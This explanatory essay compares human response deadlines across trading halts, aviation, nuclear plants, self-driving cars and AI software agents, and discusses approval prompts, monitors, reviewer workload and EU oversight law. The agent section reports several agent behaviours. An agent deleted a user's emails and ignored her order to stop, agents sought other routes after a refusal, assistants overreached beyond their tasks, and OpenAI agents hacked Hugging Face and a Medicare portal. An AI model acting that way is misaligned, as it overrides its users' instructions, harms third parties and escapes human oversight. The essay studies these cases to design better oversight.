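Trading algorithms can buy and sell thousands of times before a person has read an alarm, so allowing people minutes to respond would be useless. Exchanges instead pause trading automatically. The best-known test came in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that year. The price of a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index fell by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for 5 seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon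 after trading resumed.

A trader can hardly find out why a market is collapsing in five seconds, though a driver could brake in that time. The pause probably helped by interrupting algorithms that were reacting to one another's sales, but one recovery is not enough to prove that the pause caused it. The pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

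American regulators have since added pauses for individual shares. If a share's price reaches a set limit and stays there for 15 seconds, trading normally stops for 5 minutes, which gives people some time to look for an error.

European Union rules also require trading firms to block orders that exceed preset limits on price, value or volume, and to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. The firms' monitoring systems must produce an alert within 5 seconds of a relevant event, but the rule sets no equivalent deadline for a person to respond. More recent changes, which member states had to put into national law by 29 September 2025, require exchanges to be able to halt trading in emergencies as well as after large price movements.

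### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm can fail to stop its own system even when its staff have far longer than 5 seconds. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in the 45 minutes after the market opened. The orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second on average, and cost the firm over $460 million.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent its stock orders. The eighth still held old code, which the new orders activated by accident. That code no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it went on sending orders.

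In the hour and a half or so before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. But the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Once trading began, employees tried to find the fault while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

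The staff had time to stop trading, but they did not know what was wrong and had no procedure for a serious malfunction. A kill function would have helped only if someone had been ready to use it before finding the cause. That person would need clear authority, because stopping a trading firm by mistake also costs money.

An automatic limit would have avoided this delay. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate over the 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

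### What each method takes for granted

| | Training | Staffing | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Pilots have learned emergency procedures by heart | Two pilots are at the controls | None until the aircraft lands |
| Nuclear plants | Crews practise the actions regularly | Enough people are on site with no other emergency duties | Reactor shut down and still cooled |
| Exchanges and trading firms | Staff know when to stop an algorithm, even before they know the cause | Traders and separate risk staff both monitor it | No new trades, though existing positions can still lose money |

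Aviation's method is the most fragile of the three, because a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots will respond may go unnoticed until an accident. Good training does not remove this risk, as the crews in both 737 MAX crashes were professionals. The nuclear method tests more of its assumptions, but it works only if faults develop slowly enough for people to walk to a valve and the employer can pay for spare staff and regular drills.

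Staffing matters as much as speed in that method. The NRC does not let a plant rely on the same person both to fight a fire and to carry out a safety action during it. A company that asks one employee to supervise many automated systems would need to check for similar conflicts, since two systems could require intervention at once.

Automatic pauses require the least from people, but they work only where stopping is fairly safe. An exchange can stop trading for 5 seconds with little harm, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew still had to fly their aircraft after cutting power to the stabiliser motor.

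## How can people interrupt AI agents that act in software?

An AI agent that works in software can usually stop and wait, unlike an aircraft in flight. These agents are programs built on language models, and they use tools to carry out tasks, for example by running code, sending messages or logging in to accounts. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. If it stops halfway through a task, the files normally stay as they are until someone comes back.

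A person can take control by answering an approval prompt before an action, responding when the agent pauses after an alarm, or stopping the whole run.

| | What starts the clock | What the person must read | What happens at timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent reaches an action that needs permission | The proposed action and its likely effects | The agent normally keeps waiting |
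| Pause after an alarm | A monitor, or the agent itself, detects a problem | The alarm and what the agent has done so far | The agent stays paused, if the alarm paused it at all |
| Stop of the whole run | The person notices something wrong | Enough to decide to stop, then whatever is half finished | The agent carries on, because it made no request |

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. While it waits, it does nothing that could cause harm, so a slow answer only delays the work. But a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. The time pressure therefore comes mostly from the user's wish to get the work done. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software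 practitioners decide on permissions, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

An alarm takes longer to deal with than a prompt, because the person has to find out what the agent has already done and whether the alarm is right. Some alarms only send a message and leave the agent running, so it may take further actions before the person responds. Claude Code has an automatic mode, now the default on most individual and team plans, in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which is similar to a takeover request in a car.

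Stopping the whole run is an override, like the kill function that European trading firms must have, and it has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A typed instruction is just more text for the model to process, so a reliable stop has to cut off the agent's access to its tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, so refusing a single action is not enough.

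Stopping an agent partway through a task can also create problems. An agent moving customer records between two databases may have deleted some from the old one before copying them to the new one. Someone then has to work out which records are missing, which may take much longer than stopping the agent.

### Forty-five actions in 90 seconds

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes one action every 2 seconds. When a monitor raises an alarm, a reviewer needs 90 seconds to read what has happened and decide what to do. If the agent keeps working, it takes 45 more actions before the reviewer decides. If it waits, the user's task is delayed by 90 seconds.

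An agent works much more slowly if it has to wait for review before every action. With 90 seconds of review each, the same 45 actions would take 69 minutes. A simple prompt needs much less reading than an alarm, and people in Yan's experiment took about 8 seconds for each prompt. Even at that speed, reviewing a single agent's actions would take up four-fifths of the reviewer's time.

One reviewer can cover several agents only if each rarely needs attention. If each agent raises an alarm after an average of 10 minutes of work, and each review takes 90 seconds on average, six agents working continuously would take up 9 of every 10 minutes of the reviewer's time. A seventh would require more time than the reviewer has. The practical limit is lower because alarms sometimes arrive together and the later ones have to wait.

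| Agents (invented figures) | Average time to a decision if agents keep working | Actions the agent takes in that time | Average time to a decision if agents pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 seconds | 53 | 90 seconds |
| 2 | 129 seconds | 64 | 102 seconds |
| 4 | 225 seconds | 112 | 134 seconds |
| 6 | 900 seconds | 450 | 183 seconds |

The times come from standard queueing formulas, which assume that alarms arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. With six agents that keep working, a decision comes an average of 15 minutes after the alarm. If the agents pause, the average falls to about 3 minutes, because a paused agent raises no further alarms. Pausing leaves each agent idle for nearly a quarter of its time, but it prevents hundreds of unwanted actions when a decision is late.

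A company that sets the number of agents per reviewer by average workload would therefore overload the reviewer. With four agents, the reviewer is free 40 per cent of the time, but unless the agents pause, an alarm still takes two and a half times as long to resolve as the review itself.

### How often users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of measurements, drawn from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. It timed Claude Code's turns, which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only 1 turn in 1,000, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

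Some runs now last much longer than that. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a developer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. This is one customer's story in a company's publicity, but it shows that an agent can work while its user is probably asleep. If the agent goes wrong at midnight and doesn't pause, probably nobody will notice for hours.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they rely less on manual approval and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40 per cent. The share of turns they interrupt also rises, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for trouble.

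That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that these users catch dangerous actions in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more corrections however closely they were watching.

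The agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and asking for approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Anthropic used its own model to classify the stops and interruptions, and the data cover one company's product, used mainly for programming.

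Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, independently surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Fifty-seven per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as connecting to the internet, changing a live system or running a destructive command.

Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not much more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't replace close review of actions, because an action such as deleting a database may leave no trace in the code.

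Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. For most types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

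The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and the sample was not representative. The researchers also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. This may have removed some of the users least likely to read before they click.

### Do people catch the bad actions?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took an earlier figure of 93 per cent as a sign that human approval was not working as a safeguard. The approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

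A better test is to plant dangerous actions and count how many of them people block. Anthropic did this before it made automatic review the default in August 2026. According to the software blog Hyrax, its testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask.

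People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying access to an airport lounge or reading private messages. Yan calls this overreach. One group approved or refused every action, a second group saw only the actions that a model passed on, and a third group set rules in advance for each kind of action: always allow, ask first, or never allow.

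| | Every action | Actions a model passed on | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach that people approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who saw every prompt blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. That figure depends partly on what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68 per cent.

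The gap between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent probably has several causes. Yan described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, whereas Anthropic's testers judged commands. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had reason to be suspicious. The session also ended after 18 prompts, which left little time for fatigue. An ordinary user of a coding agent may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

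Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The second group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8 but blocked no more overreach. The group with rules did worst, because its members answered "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. This comparison is weaker than the others because Yan added people to that group after random assignment had ended, and they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had not already settled.

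The information in an approval prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A command to run an installation script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for users to judge the action.

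More time would not help someone who can't interpret a command. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment could see the whole image and lacked only time, but an agent's user often also lacks the information they need.

### Alarms that came days or weeks late

In two incidents in 2026 involving agents that OpenAI was running internally, the time to respond had passed before anyone at the company knew there was a decision to make.

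| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity | Peak from 11 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI finds out | Alert on 19 July, agents identified on 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation | Discloses the attack on 16 July | Reads OpenAI's email on 11 September |

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's internal alert came on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Even if a reviewer had stopped the agents within 2 seconds of that alert, this would have been six days after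 the attack peaked.

OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The limits of the technology therefore don't fully explain the delay, although signals are easier to recognise after the event.

The delay was longer in the other case, the breach of a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* cites the Australian prime minister as dating the breach to 18 June. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had led the company to review earlier activity. The review covered billions of runs, so a person could have watched very little of this work as it happened.

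In the opening section's terms, the detection time was nearly eight weeks and the alert time was another month. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents released by the Australian government that show how the warning reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team read it almost 36 hours later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

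OpenAI reported no evidence of continuing access, so the later delays did not give the agent more time, but they left the portal open to anyone else who found the same weakness. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

A stop button only helps if someone knows there is a reason to press it. An approval prompt, or an automatic block on actions outside the task, responds to the agent's attempt to act, so nobody has to detect a problem first. Either could in principle have come before the breach, whereas the reviews that found these incidents came after it.

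### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this class. The European Commission's *Article 14* places this duty first on the system's provider. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, detect anomalies, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

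Article 14 sets no time limits for any of this. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the time allowed depends on the system. The provider of the agent in the worked example could install a stop button that works instantly and still leave the reviewer 45 actions behind. Whether that would be enough is open to interpretation, but the duty to let people detect anomalies suggests that a button alone is not. The words "safe state" suggest that the provider must also consider half-finished work.

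The article calls for making people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness did little to help the developers in Wu's survey, who knew about incidents but still approved actions without looking closely.

Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. The rule sets no time limit for confirmation, but if nobody responds, the default is that the organisation may not act on the match.

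None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Can approval by people scale?

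Approval prompts still prevent some harm. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt and stopped well over half of the overreach, all of which would have gone through without the prompts. Even the best automatic check misses some harmful actions. The classifier in Anthropic's test missed 116 dangerous commands.

A person also knows what they wanted the agent to do, which an access rule does not capture. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the folders they were allowed to use but did more than anyone had asked. People also refuse more often when the question is worth reading. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach rather than safety decisions, but they show that users read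 the plans.

The argument against relying on approval is mostly that there is too much to review. In Wu's survey, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and reviewing agents' actions would add to that work. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Article 14 is mostly consistent with that view. But the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents show that monitoring has to include detecting problems promptly, because a person who can intervene at any time may still learn of a problem weeks later.

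Automatic limits can reduce the number of actions a person has to approve. A sandbox is an environment in which an agent can act freely but can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent. In the worked example, a cut of that size would leave a person about 7 of the 45 actions to approve, which at 90 seconds each would take about 11 minutes instead of more than an hour. The sandbox protects outside systems only if someone has set it up correctly.

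Making actions reversible also helps, because people can then undo the damage even if they decide late. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents act quickly, so even this small share adds up. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a run of 45 actions would include at least one irreversible action about 30 per cent of the time, and a run of 450 would do so 97 per cent of the time. An agent that has gone wrong may also take riskier actions than average.

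The evidence supports requiring human approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo, and using automatic pauses and limits for the rest. Many developers seem to want something similar. In Wu's survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. Wu also asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, and more than half of the responses mentioned firm limits, visible actions or changes that can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. This would help hurried users see which prompts they need to read.

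## How should a deadline be chosen?

A software agent that can pause without causing harm needs no strict deadline. For a system that keeps moving towards a hazard while it waits, a designer can set one in six steps:

1. Define the hazard, and work out the time between the earliest moment the system could detect it and the moment of harm.
2. Estimate the whole distribution of takeover times for the people who will use the system.
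3. Choose a tolerable share of missed handovers, which fixes the takeover time to allow for.
4. Add the time for detection and alerting, and the time the person's action needs to take effect.
5. Compare the total with the warning the system can give.
6. Specify the timeout default, and check that it still has time to work.

The steps depend on one another. The designer can't decide how many missed handovers are tolerable without knowing what the system does after one, and so needs a draft of the timeout default early.

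### A worked example

A car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), and a broken-down lorry is blocking its lane. The car's sensors reach 250 metres, a distance it covers in 6.9 seconds. All the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose drivers' takeover times have a mean of 3.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. That is a plausible amount of variation. In the 28 groups of drivers that Liang and colleagues tabulate in their review, the standard deviation was between about a quarter and three-fifths of the mean. If the times are log-normal, their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with

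variance = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3.0)²) = 0.223

mean = ln(3.0) − 0.223 ÷ 2 = 0.987

The standard deviation of the logarithms is the square root of 0.223, or 0.472. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, 2.1 per cent of values lie beyond that point, so about 1 driver in 47 would need more than 7 seconds. The table compares these results with those from assuming that the takeover times themselves were normally distributed.

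| | Log-normal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who need more than 5 seconds | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Drivers who need more than 7 seconds | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Drivers who need more than 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.0002% |
| Time within which 99% respond | 8.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer at 5 seconds and very different ones at 10. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted their data better than a normal one, but they fitted it to group averages, so the shape of the tail for individual drivers is still an assumption. They also warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their data cannot support a general rule about a safe time budget. If 1 driver in 100 is asleep, no deadline of a few seconds will bring the share of missed handovers below 1 per cent.

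Zhang and colleagues found that practice also shortens takeover times, by about 1 second from the first takeover to the second. If the mean of 3.0 seconds came from practised participants, the mean for a first request might be 4.0 seconds. With the same relative spread, the share of drivers who need more than 7 seconds would rise from 2.1 to 7.8 per cent, and the time needed for 99 per cent to respond would rise from 8.1 to 10.7 seconds.

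To choose a tolerable share of missed requests, the designer has to consider the whole fleet. If 100,000 cars each make one urgent request a month, drivers will miss about 25,000 requests a year with a 7-second deadline and about 3,200 with a 10-second one. If the car stops automatically when the driver misses the deadline, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops leads to a crash, the fleet will have about 25 crashes a year with the shorter deadline and about 3 with the longer one. If the car instead hits the obstacle whenever the driver is late, the fleet will have about 25,000 crashes or 3,200, and neither is acceptable. The timeout default therefore affects the number of crashes far more than the extra 3 seconds does.

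Suppose the designer accepts 1 missed handover in 100 and therefore allows 8.1 seconds for the takeover. With the same detection time, alert time and braking as in the opening example, the total is as follows.

| At 130 km/h | Seconds | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.5 | 54 |
| Alert | 0.5 | 18 |
| Takeover time | 8.1 | 293 |
| Braking at 5 metres per second squared | 3.6 | 130 |
| Total needed | 13.7 | 495 |
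| Available from the sensors | 6.9 | 250 |
| Shortfall | 6.8 | 245 |

The car in the example needs about twice its sensor range of 250 metres. At that range, detection, alerting and braking leave the driver 1.3 seconds to respond, and only about 6 per cent of the drivers in the example are that fast. During the 10-second wait in UN Regulation 157 alone, the car would travel farther than its sensors can reach.

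### Making up the shortfall

The car could drive more slowly. At 74 km/h, the same detection, alert, takeover and braking fit within 250 metres. This would work in a traffic jam, but few people would buy a motorway system that had to drive so much more slowly than other traffic.

The car could also receive earlier warning of the hazard. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles. A map or a message from another car could easily give 495 metres' notice of roadworks. Neither would help with a lorry that broke down a few seconds ago and has not transmitted a warning.

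Shortening the takeover time would close only part of the shortfall in the example. Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device added 1.3 seconds on average, and they advise against allowing handheld tasks where a takeover could be urgent. If every driver in the example had been holding a device, and a ban took 1.3 seconds off the mean, 99 per cent would respond within about 4.5 seconds, assuming the same relative spread. That saves 3.6 seconds, or just over half of the shortfall.

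The remaining option is for the car to stop without the driver's help. It needs 1.5 seconds to detect the lorry and 3.6 to brake, so it can stop with 1.8 seconds to spare. The alert takes half a second, which leaves the driver 1.3 seconds to respond before the car has to brake. Avoiding the crash no longer depends on a takeover request, but the request is still useful because someone may have to drive round the lorry afterwards.

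### Fixed or adaptive deadlines

A fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. In their review, Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer must also allow for prediction errors. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the outcome, which includes both safety and comfort, improves as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, peaks, and then slowly gets worse because drivers find the handover inefficient or mistake an early request for a false alarm. They have not fitted this inverted U to data, and the studies they cite disagree about where the peak is. Wan and Wu considered 10 seconds acceptable, whereas the older people tested by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15.

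The review's estimate of an average buffer of 6 seconds depends partly on which time budgets researchers tested. In eight of the ten experiments behind it, the researchers recommended at least the longest budget they had tested, and in two of those eight they had tested only one. Wu tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. Without that experiment, the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds. If Wu had stopped at 11 seconds and recommended that, the average would be 5.6. The average might also have been higher if the other researchers had tested longer budgets.

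Experiments that vary the buffer give better evidence. The review describes one by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), who tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit. That is a minimum for safety in one set of conditions, and a comfortable buffer could be longer.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 drivers each make nine takeovers in a simulator at 100 km/h, with three traffic densities and a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Handovers went best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, when drivers were more satisfied, felt less at risk and braked more gently.

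But every request came 7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Drivers who responded that fast may have been more skilled or had an easier situation. The result doesn't show that a slow driver would do better with more time, though other reasons make that likely. The experiment also couldn't test a buffer of 8 seconds.

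Most of the drivers said they would have liked more than 7 seconds. From their answers, Liang and colleagues derived a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, the rule gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but gives one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds only 8.40. The rule matched drivers' preferences with an average error 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget, but a longer fixed budget would probably also have matched them better than 7 seconds did. None of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

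An adaptive system also needs to predict accurately how quickly the individual driver will take over. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a model trained on the mean takeover times of 519 groups and conditions from earlier studies. Such a model can estimate a group's average takeover time, but it was not trained to identify the slowest person in the group.

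Cameras that follow the driver's gaze could help, but the review by Liang and colleagues is inconsistent about how reliable they are. In the text, Liang and colleagues count gaze among the signals ready for use, but in their comparison of sensors they describe the evidence as still emerging and note that poor lighting or a blocked view can interfere.

Prediction errors can be dangerous. Suppose the system predicts 2 seconds for a driver who needs 6 to make the first input. Under the rule above, the driver gets 8.35 seconds, which leaves 2.35 seconds after that input, less than the 3.6 seconds it takes to brake from 130 km/h.

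A fixed deadline is also easier for drivers to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Knowing how much time they will have may also help, though the finding is only about anticipating when the request will come.

Adapting the deadline to the driver also reduces privacy. The system may need to record where drivers look, measure their heart rate or keep a history of their responses, and such data could reveal an illness or a drinking problem. Deleting the data after each trip would protect drivers, but then engineers could not find out why the car had given someone too little time.

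A reasonable compromise is a fixed minimum that the system may lengthen but never shorten. A wrong prediction could then cause an unnecessarily early request but could not take time away from a driver who needed it. But a car can give longer notice only of hazards it has already identified. In the worked example, the sensors allow at most 6.9 seconds, however drowsy the driver looks. The car can, however, slow down in advance when the driver seems likely to respond late.

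### Should urgent handovers exist at all?

Some handover requests will go unanswered, so a system needs a default action that is safe without the driver when a request times out. With that default in place, nobody needs to take over urgently. A system without one should not drive where a missed request may cause a crash. By this argument, designers should abolish urgent handovers and require every system to reach a safe state by itself.

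The evidence that hurried drivers tend to respond worse supports this view. People also help least when they have the least time. Liang and colleagues limit their adaptive deadlines mainly to situations that are not time-critical, because another vehicle suddenly cutting in leaves little room to give the driver enough time. The argument is stronger for most software agents, since pausing them usually does little harm.

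The main objection is that some systems, such as aircraft in flight, have no safe state to reach. A car can stop, but sometimes only in a tunnel or a fast lane. Stopping there by default when the deadline passes is risky but won't always cause a crash, and a driver who takes over may reduce the risk.

Asking the driver to take over helps only if a hurried takeover is safer than an automatic stop. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 automatic stops in a fast lane ends in a crash, as does 1 in 10,000 hurried takeovers. If 98 per cent of drivers respond in time and the car stops for the rest, asking first cuts the risk by 88 per cent compared with always stopping automatically. But if 1 in 500 hurried takeovers ends in a crash, asking first nearly doubles the risk. Measuring takeover time alone would not show which case is closer to the truth.

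Abolition would also be expensive, because every Level 3 car would in effect have to become a Level 4 car.

The case for abolishing handover deadlines is convincing where the system can safely stop. Elsewhere, a system could still ask for help, provided the designer can show that the system is acceptably safe when nobody answers. If the designer cannot show this, as with an aircraft, a trained person has to follow the task throughout, since calling back someone who has been reading is not an adequate substitute.

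### How to test a deadline

Testing a deadline requires far more people than most takeover experiments have had. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 respond in time, the share of drivers who would miss the deadline could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Liang's 57 drivers all avoided a crash, but the failure rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers would miss a deadline, a manufacturer would have to test 299 people without a miss. If one person missed it, the manufacturer would have to test 473 people in total, with no other misses.

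These calculations assume that the participants resemble the system's users and that each person counts only once. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, which means many responses came from drivers who had already practised. A manufacturer should use each person's first response.

The manufacturer should also test people who are likely to be slow. Zhang and colleagues recommend including drivers over 80, and found that people who had their eyes closed before the takeover took about 1.2 seconds longer than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Testing the slowest groups shows whether the deadline works for them, but the manufacturer must weight the results by how common those groups are before estimating the share of all handovers that would fail.

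People who never respond have to count as misses. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers leave non-responders out of the average takeover time, which makes the average look better than it is. They also ask researchers to publish every individual response time, because a mean and a standard deviation do not show how long the slowest responses take.

Drivers tend to respond faster when they have less time, so a manufacturer that changes the deadline has to repeat the test and should check again how well people drive after taking over.

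Some trials should come without warning, after an hour or more of uneventful automation. Nuclear plants do something similar when they test a randomly chosen crew without extra preparation. On the road, the car could issue a takeover request while the lane ahead is clear and keep driving safely until the driver responds. Drivers who see no hazard may take their time, so such a trial would tend to overestimate the time they need in an emergency. Frequent trials could also teach drivers to ignore real requests, so they would have to be rare. Drivers would also need to agree to the trials when they start using the system.

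The final check on a deadline is records from ordinary use. For every takeover request, the car should record when it detected the problem, when the alarm sounded, when the driver first acted, and what the car did by default if time ran out. It should keep recording after the takeover, because in the cases Wang and Zhou studied, the danger often increased after the system had disengaged.

Wang and Zhou also suggest a way to find takeover requests that came too late. They modelled how drivers brake after taking over and applied the model to the driving just before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a person would. A manufacturer could search its records for other times when the car closed in this way without warning the driver.

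With enough cars on the road, a manufacturer can soon tell from its records if the deadline was badly chosen. If 1,000 cars each make one urgent request a month and the designer planned for 1 per cent of requests to fail, about 10 should fail each month. Twenty-five failures in a month would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and the manufacturer should then lower the system's maximum speed or suspend its use until it has found the cause.

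## When does the law excuse a late or wrong response in an emergency?

A late or wrong response to an emergency counts as negligence only if a reasonable person would have done better in the same emergency. American courts call this rule the emergency doctrine. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, so most cases are claims for compensation, not prosecutions. The doctrine can protect a driver who takes over in time and then swerves the wrong way. It gives much less protection to someone who misses a takeover request, because responding was their job.

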